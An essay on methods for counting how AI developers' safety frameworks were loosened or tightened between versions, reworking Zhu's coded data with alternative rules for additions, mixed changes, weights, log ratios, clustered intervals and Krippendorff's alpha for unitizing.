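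Starting from the older version, as Zhu does, removes part of this problem. Weakened and strengthened commitments then come from the same list, and a developer's change of style between versions can't affect how many there are. But additions come from the newer version, so a developer that starts writing in more detail will seem to have added more commitments.

### What additions do to the totals

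Zhu's loosening share leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If each of them counted as a tightening, loosenings would no longer be a majority. The last column below is a new calculation from the published counts.

| Revisions | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Share without additions | Share with additions as tightenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 230 | 76 | 173 | 75% | 48% |
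| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |

Because of the one-change discrepancy for DeepMind's version 3.0, the pooled total could be 480 instead of 479, but the share is 48% either way.

Nine of the twelve revisions mostly loosen when additions are excluded, but only six do when they are included. xAI's August 2025 revision is then exactly balanced, with 17 loosenings among 34 changes. Meta's revision has a large effect on the pooled figure. Without it, 219 of the remaining 398 changes (55%) are loosenings.

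The 48% also depends on nearly all of the 173 additions being real tightenings. If 20 of them were not, loosenings would again outnumber tightenings, by 230 to 229.

### Removals count, but additions don't

Zhu counts a removed commitment as a loosening but gives an added one no direction. If the versions in each pair were swapped, as if the developer had published the newer text first, each addition would become a removal. A measure that treats both directions alike should then produce the opposite result.

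For the eight revisions with a published account, Zhu reports 148 weakened commitments, 39 removed or relocated, 54 strengthened and 151 added. The rule doesn't count additions, so 187 of 241 changes, or 78%, are loosenings. If the versions are compared in reverse order, the 151 additions become removals and the 54 strengthened commitments become weakened ones, which makes 205 loosenings. The 148 weakened commitments become tightenings, and the 39 removals become additions, which aren't counted. Loosenings are then 205 of 353 changes, or 58%, and the share would be higher because mixed changes count as loosenings in either order. The rule therefore produces a majority of loosenings whether the developers loosened their policies or tightened them.

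Tightenings and loosenings can be treated alike in two ways. Leaving out both removals and additions gives 148 loosenings among 202 changes, or 73%. Including both gives 187 among 392, or 48%. The first figure is close to Zhu's 78%, so most of Zhu's figure does not come from the uneven treatment. The larger question is whether new commitments belong in the same total as changes to old ones.

### Whether a new commitment is a tightening

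The argument for counting additions is that a new duty gives a developer more to do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals. GovAI's reviewers first reacted negatively to the revision, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to view it more positively as they studied it, particularly because of these two additions. They note that Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. A loosening share calculated without additions would leave out the changes that improved their assessment.

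However, some new commitments require very little. Anthropic must now publish a Roadmap, but it describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets "rather than being hard commitments". A coder who counted each goal as a tightening would credit the company with duties it says it has not taken on. GovAI also finds that the contents of the Risk Reports broadly match what California and the EU already expect developers to provide. The company's workload may therefore have grown less than one would expect from the number of additions, although this overlap doesn't make the new text less demanding.

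New text can also loosen a policy. OpenAI's version 2 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, and DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider competitors' risk when it decides on deployment. Zhu codes both changes as weakenings, although DeepMind's earlier framework had no such provision. If Zhu coded all new permissions as weakenings, the remaining additions are more likely to be tightenings, which strengthens the case for counting them.

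Matching errors can also change the balance. Suppose a coder missed the new counterparts of ten commitments that Anthropic weakened in version 3.0. The coder would record the ten old commitments as removals, which still count as loosenings, and their counterparts as additions. The number of loosenings would stay at 56, but their share would fall from 65% to 58% if additions are counted, and stay at 93% if they are left out. Leaving additions out doesn't help when the missed commitment became stricter, because the coder would record it as a removal and so count a tightening as a loosening.

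Removals need the same scrutiny, since a company may drop a promise because it has kept it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal that the company removed from its Roadmap in October 2026 because it had met it. The goal was to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. A coder who compared the old and new Roadmaps would find the goal missing and, under Zhu's rule, record a loosening. A study that covers promises with a deadline therefore needs a separate code for promises kept.

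For commitments like those in Zhu's data, it is probably best to calculate the share only from commitments that survive in changed form, and to publish the numbers of additions and removals beside it. Readers can then see the 73% without having to accept that a new reporting duty cancels out a weaker security standard.

### Mixed changes combined with additions

A coder could count Zhu's 54 mixed changes as loosenings, count them as tightenings, leave them out, or split each into one loosening and one tightening. Combining these four rules with the two for additions gives eight pooled shares from the same coding sheet. Zhu publishes two of these shares, 75% and 70%, and the others are new calculations.

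| Rule for mixed changes | Additions left out | Additions as tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening | 75% | 48% |
| Set aside | 70% | 42% |
| Split into one of each | 64% | 43% |
| Tightening | 58% | 37% |

The shares are all above half in the first column and all below half in the second. So the rule for additions determines whether tightenings or loosenings are in the majority, and the rule for mixed changes affects only the size of that majority.

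Splitting an edit that both tightens and loosens a policy seems the most accurate rule where the text allows it, since both effects are real. It doesn't work for an edit such as the one to internal models in Anthropic's version 3.1, whose two effects come from the same words. It also pulls the share towards 50%, because it adds one unit to each side, however minor one of the effects is.

### Merging changes into sections

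Merging has the opposite effect to splitting. If several loosenings are in one section and the tightenings are spread over many, counting by section reduces the number of loosenings more than the number of tightenings. Additions could be merged in the same way in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Its contents list shows one top-level section for the Roadmap and another for the Risk Reports, so a count by section would merge all the new duties on those subjects into two units.

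The only published test of merging in this field is Zhu's recount of disclosure by section, which lowered the share that developers' accounts failed to identify from 64% of changes to 49% of sections. The recount covers 170 sections, with an average of about 2.3 changes each. A section counts as identified if the account identifies any change in it, even if the account omits several others.

Zhu also tried a majority rule, which counts a section as unidentified if more than half of its changes are unidentified, and got 58%. Grouping by section lowers the figure by six points under one rule and by fifteen under the other, so the choice of rule matters at least as much as the choice of unit.

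The released coding sheet should be enough to find out how merging would change the loosening share, which this test does not show. The sheet has an outcome code and the text of both versions for each of the 710 rows, and Zhu states that the released scripts calculate every statistic in the paper from it. Those statistics include the section figures, so the files must link each change to its section. A researcher could group the loosenings and tightenings by section and apply a majority rule. This analysis could cover all twelve revisions, because the direction of a change doesn't depend on whether the developer published an account.

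Researchers may also be able to use the sheet to test the effect of splitting. Zhu recorded which of the six dimensions, such as scope or actor, each material change affected. If some rows list several dimensions, a researcher could count each dimension as a separate change and check whether loosenings split into more pieces than tightenings. This would give a first estimate of *a* and *b*.

### Weights

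A researcher who thinks that some changes matter more than others can give each a weight and calculate

- Weighted loosening share = total weight of loosenings / total weight of all tightenings and loosenings

If a commitment keeps the same total weight however finely the coder divides it, splitting no longer affects the shares of tightenings and loosenings. But someone has to choose the weights, and a single choice can decide the result. For example, if replacing "Do not release" counts more than three times as much as each of the other changes in Meta's revision, the revision counts as mostly a loosening.

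A researcher who sets the weights after seeing the codes could produce this outcome, perhaps without meaning to. It would be safer for two people to set the weights independently before comparing the versions.

Political scientists sometimes estimate weights from data instead. Däubler and Benoit use a statistical model to learn how strongly each policy topic relates to the left-right divide, while assuming as little as possible beforehand about what counts as left or right. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI safety policies, because developers have published nineteen labelled revisions, while the Manifesto Project has thousands of manifestos. Even with more revisions, a model could show only which changes tend to occur together, not how much each one matters. Two minor procedural edits might always appear together, while a change as rare as dropping a commitment to pause would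 appear too few times to reveal much of a pattern.

### Log ratios

The loosening share also has a problem at its limits. It is 100% for a revision with one loosening and no tightenings, and would be 100% for one with fifty. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, describe the same flaw in a measure of party positions that compares left-wing with right-wing statements. A party with five statements, all left-wing, gets the same score as one with 500. They propose the logarithm of the ratio instead. For safety frameworks it would be

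- Log ratio = log((*L* + 0.5) / (*T* + 0.5))

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the formula defined when one count is zero and makes the result more stable when both are small. A score of zero means loosenings and tightenings are equal in number, and a positive score means there are more loosenings. Anthropic's revision from 2.2 to 3.0 scores 2.53, and Meta's revision scores −0.16.

For a given *a* and *b*, splitting changes shifts the log ratio by the same amount whatever the balance was before (ignoring the small effect of the 0.5). If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the log ratio rises by about 1.1. The loosening share would rise by 25 points from 50% but by only six from 90%. If a unit splits loosenings more finely than tightenings, and by the same ratio in every revision, each log ratio is too high but the differences between revisions are still correct.

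But a log ratio can still hide how little evidence there is. xAI's revision of February 2025, with its single loosening, scores 1.10, the same as the 306 pooled changes, but its score is far less certain. By Lowe and colleagues' approximation, the 95% interval for the pooled score runs from 0.84 to 1.36. The interval for xAI's would run from about −2.1 to 4.3, though Lowe and colleagues recommend the approximation only for larger counts than xAI's.

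Their argument for the logarithm also fits manifestos better than frameworks, because it starts from how readers perceive emphasis. If a party has made 50 statements for European integration and 20 against, readers barely notice one more against, but they do notice it when the party has made ten for and four against. A duty in a framework keeps its force however many others the framework contains. If a developer has already loosened 50 commitments and then drops its promise to test models before release, the last change may matter more than all the others.

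The method also treats statements in the same category as interchangeable, but two loosenings often aren't. Nor can it correct poor data. Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012), in *How to scale coded text units without bias*, recommend log ratios as an immediate improvement when some coded documents aren't real manifestos, but see better documents as the long-term solution. A study of frameworks would still need a sound list of changes.

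### Two levels and wider intervals

If the coder has recorded the section of each change, publishing results for two units, such as commitments and sections, takes less work than choosing weights. If both show a majority of loosenings, readers can be more confident that the majority doesn't result from the choice of unit. If they disagree, researchers have to leave open whether the policy was loosened or tightened overall, or explain why one unit suits their question better.

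Confidence intervals need a different correction because changes made in the same revision are related. Zhu gives a 95% interval of 70% to 80% for the pooled loosening share, using a formula that treats the 306 changes as independent. To compare different kinds of developer account, Zhu uses a test that keeps each revision's changes together, because a simpler test that assumed independence would overstate the precision.

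The same caution can apply to direction. One standard method treats each revision, or each developer, as a cluster of *nᵢ* changes with *Lᵢ* loosenings. With *k* clusters, *n* changes in total and a pooled share *p*, the standard error is

- Standard error = √[*k* / (*k* − 1) × Σ(*Lᵢ* − *pnᵢ*)²] / *n*

The term in brackets after Σ is the gap between a cluster's loosenings and the number it would have if it matched the pooled share. The more the clusters differ, the wider the interval. The clustered intervals use the *t* distribution because there are few clusters. The 70–80% is the only figure in the table that comes from Zhu.

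| Treated as independent | Additions left out | Additions as tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Each change | 70–80% | 44–52% |
| Each revision | 63–88% | 31–65% |
| Each developer | 58–92% | 27–69% |

The last row is only a rough guide because it is based on just seven developers. Still, loosenings make up the majority of changes to existing commitments across even the widest interval. When additions are included, the data don't show whether tightenings or loosenings are more common.

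None of the intervals in the table accounts for the choice of unit or rule. Counting additions moves the estimate to 48%, which is 22 points below the narrow interval of 70% to 80%.

### The pause commitment

All of these methods leave something to judgement, as Anthropic's commitment to pause shows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 drops this language. GovAI quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, as saying its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

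The opening sentence describes what Anthropic published in 2023, and its main verb, "released", is not one of Zhu's commitment verbs, so a coder might not give it a row. Zhu instead records the change through more specific promises, such as not training comparable models without the required security and deleting a model's weights if the company could not protect them. These two rows are among the revision's 56 loosenings.

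If Anthropic had kept both promises and changed everything else in the same way, the revision would have had 54 loosenings and 4 tightenings, and the loosening share would still have been 93%. Even if the pause accounted for ten rows, keeping it would lower the share only to 92%. A reader therefore can't tell from the share whether Anthropic kept or dropped the part of the policy that drew the most criticism.

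Weighting could make the change visible, but the right weight depends on how important the commitment was. With additions counted as tightenings, the pooled data for all seven developers have 230 loosenings and 249 tightenings. If the pause were coded as a single row with a weight above 20, loosenings would again outnumber tightenings. Someone who sees the pause as the core of the policy could easily defend such a weight.

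GovAI's reviewers give reasons for both a high and a low weight. The commitment to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments and competitors. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the policy had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to a competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

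That history makes it hard even to say when Anthropic gave up the commitment. Zhu records a loosening of the pause in version 2.0 and the loss of related promises in version 3.0. A reader who considers the escape clause decisive might attribute the change mainly to version 2.0, while one who relied on the opening sentence would attribute it mainly to version 3.0. According to GovAI, others think the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

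Anthropic's later conduct doesn't settle the weight either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also called for slowing down and announced voluntary steps. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks.

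The old commitment was for situations where safeguards were inadequate and Anthropic might have preferred to continue. Anthropic slowed down without it, which could suggest that the commitment mattered little. But the company described the training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular safety risk, and chose its length itself.

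## Whether coders find the same units

The totals include a commitment, such as the pause commitment, only if a coder lists it as a unit. A count of tightenings and loosenings is therefore reproducible only if a second coder would list much the same units from the same two texts. Researchers rarely check this, and usually check whether coders who already share a list give each unit the same code.

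The standard measure of agreement on codes is Krippendorff's alpha:

- Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares the coders' observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if they assigned codes by chance. Alpha is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, and Krippendorff considers values below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that the measure applies to "predefined units", so the coders need a common list of units before anyone can calculate it. Even an alpha of 1 is not evidence that the list is right.

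### Equal numbers of different units

Harold Guetzkow proposed the first measure of agreement on units in 1950. If one coder finds *n₁* units and another finds *n₂*, it is

- U = |*n₁* − *n₂*| / (*n₁* + *n₂*)

U measures disagreement, so it is zero when both coders find the same number of units. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, objects that equal counts do not show whether the coders found the same units. Two coders could each find three commitments on a page with none in common.

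Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing compares the boundaries instead. It has the same form as ordinary alpha, but disagreement is now an amount of text. When two units overlap, the disagreement is the number of words that belong to only one of them. A unit that overlaps with nothing counts as twice its own length. The observed disagreement is the average of these amounts, and the expected disagreement is the average if the units were in random positions. If the coders have only marked units and not coded them, Krippendorff's formula for the latter simplifies to

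- Expected disagreement = sum of squared unit lengths / sum of unit lengths

where both sums include the units of both coders.

Suppose coder A reads a passage of 100 words and marks three commitments, in words 1–20, 21–40 and 61–80. Coder B also marks three, but treats words 1–40 as one commitment and splits words 61–80 into two of 10 words each. B's first unit differs from each of A's first two by 20 words, and A's third unit differs from each of B's last two by 10. The average difference over these four overlaps is 15. The squared lengths of all six units sum to 3,000 and their lengths to 120, so the expected disagreement is 3,000/120, or 25, and alpha is 1 − 15/25, or 0.40.

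The table compares A with B and two other coders. The last column gives a related coefficient by Krippendorff, which measures only how far coders agree on which words are relevant, regardless of how they divide the text.

| Coder | Units marked, by word | U | Alpha for unitizing | Alpha for relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1–40, 61–70, 71–80 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| C | 41–45, 46–60, 81–100 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.91 |
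| D | the same as A, plus 91–95 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

By Guetzkow's measure, D is the only coder who disagrees with A, although D found all of A's units and C found none of them. The last two columns together show that A and B agree completely on which words contain commitments and disagree only on how to divide them. A better rule for splitting could fix that, but A and C would need to discuss what a commitment is.

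Alpha for unitizing can also include the codes, by treating an overlap between differently coded units as disagreement. In Krippendorff's example, two observers mark nine units between them. Alpha is 0.515 for the units alone and 0.488 with the codes, so nearly all the disagreement is about the units. Krippendorff says neither value would be acceptable by any standard.

Because the measure weights units by length, D's extra five-word unit hardly lowers alpha. This is a weakness when coding safety frameworks, where a short footnote can exempt a whole class of models from a safeguard. A study should therefore also list the units that only one coder found.

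Few studies have used the measure, partly because the complexity of Krippendorff's original version put off potential users. He then published a simpler version, but withdrew it after researchers at the University of Caen found it insensitive to some disagreements. Free software now calculates the current version.

### How far manifesto coders differ

The Manifesto Project probably has the best evidence on trained coders, because it has many people divide the same practice text into quasi-sentences. *Day 6*, a set of lecture slides (Benoit 2012), plots how many each coder found. The standard deviation is 19 quasi-sentences. The chart's axis runs from 120 to 220, so that is between 9% and 16% of the typical count. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, two coders picked at random would differ by about 21 quasi-sentences on average.

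Guetzkow's U for such a pair would be between 0.05 and 0.09. U compares only the number of units each coder found, so even when it looks small, the coders may have divided the text in different places.

Däubler and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same test, which they describe as the largest of its kind, and explain two of its limits. The coders were new and still in training, so experienced coders might differ less. But trainees with especially bad first results received corrections and repeated the test, and only their second attempts count, so the spread would presumably have been wider without that help.

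A passage in Benoit's slides shows how such differences arise. It consists of five natural sentences from a 1970s manifesto of New Zealand's National Party. The project's master coding divides it into seven quasi-sentences, partly by splitting "a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" at the "and". It doesn't split the sentence in which the party promises to restore the National Development Council and resume consultation with industry. Both halves of that sentence can stand alone, which is the handbook's test, so a coder who applied the test strictly would find at least eight quasi-sentences.

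The master coder put full employment and the dignity of labour in different categories, but put the two promises about the council and consultation in the same one. The coder may therefore have used the categories to decide where to divide the text. This makes little difference to topic percentages. But if a developer revising a policy kept the council and dropped the consultation, the number of losses counted would depend on whether the two promises had been treated as one unit or two.

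The unit boundaries in most manifestos can't be checked against a second coder's, because a single coder has coded nearly all of them, once, as Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) note in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*. In their own experiment, several trained coders worked on the same texts, but according to Benoit's slides the texts were already divided into units, so the experiment tested only the codes. Some of the project's coders also left poor records of their units. When Benoit and colleagues entered the hand-coded manifestos into spreadsheets, they had to note whether the coder had marked the boundaries almost always, sometimes or almost never. In a number of cases, the number of codes in the margin didn't match the number of marked units.

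Pledge researchers test whether coders find the same units. In one test, nine people separately searched a Canadian manifesto for pledges. This is closer to listing a developer's commitments than any test that gives coders the units in advance.

### Segmentation by machine

A program could remove the differences between human coders by making all the cuts itself. Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, test three ways of finding and labelling statements in one step:

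- a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each word in the light of its neighbours
- a language model that they trained further to turn plain text into divided and labelled text
- a language model that works from a few examples in its prompt, with restrictions on what it can output.

They report competitive accuracy on the raw text of manifestos. They then applied their method to UK House of Commons records, which nobody had divided by hand, to trace how four major parties' positions changed over three decades.

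This makes large collections usable, but it doesn't settle where the boundaries should be. The program learns them from the project's coders, and only one person divided most of the manifestos. It will consistently repeat what it learned, including any habit of splitting a sentence only when the parts belong to different categories. Its units are also statements on political topics, so it might well leave "we will test every model and publish the results" as one unit.

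No comparable training data exist for safety frameworks; the closest is Zhu's sheet of 710 rows. A researcher could instead give a general language model the codebook and ask it to mark every commitment. Running the same model several times would show how consistently it marks the same units. A human coder, or at least an unrelated model, would be needed to test whether others would choose those units too.

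### The untested list of commitments

Zhu's three repeat runs agreed well on outcomes such as "weakened" and "removed", with an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91. But these runs, like the later blind recoding and second coding, started from the existing list of commitments, so they tested whether commitments were coded consistently, not whether coders would identify the same commitments.

The runs did have to find each commitment's counterpart in the later version, and they exposed errors in that matching. They could not show that the list lacked a commitment or that one row should have been three. Zhu also checked all 2,130 quoted fields against the documents, which confirms that the quotations are accurate but can't reveal a missing passage. Of the six clarifications Zhu added to the codebook after the first pass, only the one about a sentence in xAI's framework concerns what should have its own row.

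The sheet does allow one partial check, because four documents appear in it twice, as the later text of one version pair and the earlier text of the next. Zhu traced 43 commitments from xAI's August 2025 framework into the December 2025 version, and recorded five additions and one loosening, which could have been a removal. If each commitment had its own counterpart, the December version should contain 47 or 48 commitments, and the next pair does start with 48.

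This agreement is reassuring, but it covers only the numbers, and the same procedure produced both lists. The model may even have reused one list to make the other. The sheet contains the wording of every row, so a researcher could compare the two lists passage by passage for all four documents.

A fuller test needs a list from someone who has never seen Zhu's:

1. Choose whole sections from several developers' frameworks, including tables and footnotes. A sample of existing rows won't do, because it can't contain anything the list missed.
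2. Give two people clean copies of the earlier versions and the codebook, and ask each to mark where every commitment begins and ends.
3. Calculate alpha for unitizing and alpha for relevant text, and sort the differences into missed units, splits and merges.
4. Have each person trace and code their own list, then compare the loosening shares.

The last step matters because two different lists can still lead to the same conclusion. A second coder would have to find 154 more tightenings of existing commitments, and no more loosenings, to make the two counts equal in Zhu's pooled data. For Meta's revision, finding two missed loosenings would make the counts equal.

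Alpha for unitizing also assumes that each unit is one continuous stretch of text, but some commitments are not continuous. Zhu's row on Meta's high-risk models joins a table cell to a sentence in another section. Obligations are usually even more scattered. For scattered units, the researcher can divide the document into small fixed segments and then ask the coders which segments belong together. Each coder's grouping gives every pair of segments the code "same unit" or "different units". Ordinary alpha applies because the pairs are predefined, but it will tend to look more precise than it is because the pairs are not independent.

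### Codebook rules for finding units

The most useful rule is to finish dividing the text into units before anyone starts coding. *Segmenting the Data* explains that a coder who does both at once has to decide where a topic ends as well as what it is, and that this burden makes coders' decisions vary. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* similarly recommends that researchers working with interview transcripts first standardise the units of text, then improve the coding scheme until coders make acceptably few errors. It describes this approach as especially useful when one knowledgeable person will do all the final coding, as is likely in small studies of safety frameworks.

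Coders comparing two versions of a framework should also divide each version into units before they see a redline. Otherwise they may split a sentence where the developer edited it and leave a similar sentence whole because nothing in it changed. But a coder who works on the versions separately could divide the same sentence differently in each and record an addition the developer never made. A program can prevent this by copying the unit boundaries from the old version wherever the wording is identical.

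The researcher should then freeze the list of units and record any later change, along with the reason for it. Some problems will appear only during coding, for instance when two halves of a unit change in opposite directions. If the coder splits that unit, the same rule has to apply to similar units that did not change. Otherwise only changed units will be split, which would inflate the share of units coded as changed.

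Coders also need fixed rules for the passages in safety frameworks that they are most likely to treat differently from one another. The following rules would be consistent with counting each edit once.

| Passage | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List that defines scope | one unit, with a label for each item | the tests Anthropic expects its audits to include |
| List of illustrations | no separate units | risks introduced by "such as" |
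| Footnote | a unit if it creates, limits or removes a duty | OpenAI's exception for derived models |
| Duplicate | one unit with two locations, unless the wording differs in substance | Anthropic's promise of interim measures, in the summary and section 6.2 |
| Definition | one unit of its own type, with links to the duties that use it | DeepMind's level of research acceleration |
| Table cell | read with its row and column headings; identical cells share a label | OpenAI's three promises to halt development |

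Other choices would also be defensible. A researcher could count OpenAI's three promises separately, provided they write that rule into the codebook before coding begins. Benoit and colleagues even wrote down how to number a unit that runs across a page break.

Finally, the coder should record the smallest units that might matter and label each with the larger units it belongs to. Anthropic's "Audits" provision could have these rows:

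| Segment | Natural sentence | Commitment | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| audit the security programme | 1 | Audits | 4.2 |
| assess the security programme | 1 | Audits | 4.2 |
| share the findings with management | 1 | Audits | 4.2 |
| independent validation | 2 | Audits | 4.2 |
| sample-based audit | 3 | Audits | 4.2 |
| testing by expert red-teamers | 4 | Audits | 4.2 |

A spreadsheet can turn these six segments into four sentences, one commitment or one section without anyone rereading the policy.

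The labels also let the researcher calculate agreement at each level. If coders A and B had both labelled words 1–40 as one provision and words 61–80 as another, alpha would rise from 0.40 for their original units to 1 for provisions. The researcher could then publish a count of provisions with some confidence, but would know that the count of smaller units needed more work. Merging units wouldn't help A and C, who marked none of the same words.

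Coders usually need a few rounds of practice before they agree. The alpha they publish should come from a section they haven't yet discussed, since agreement on a section after someone has corrected their coding is weak evidence that they will agree on the next one.
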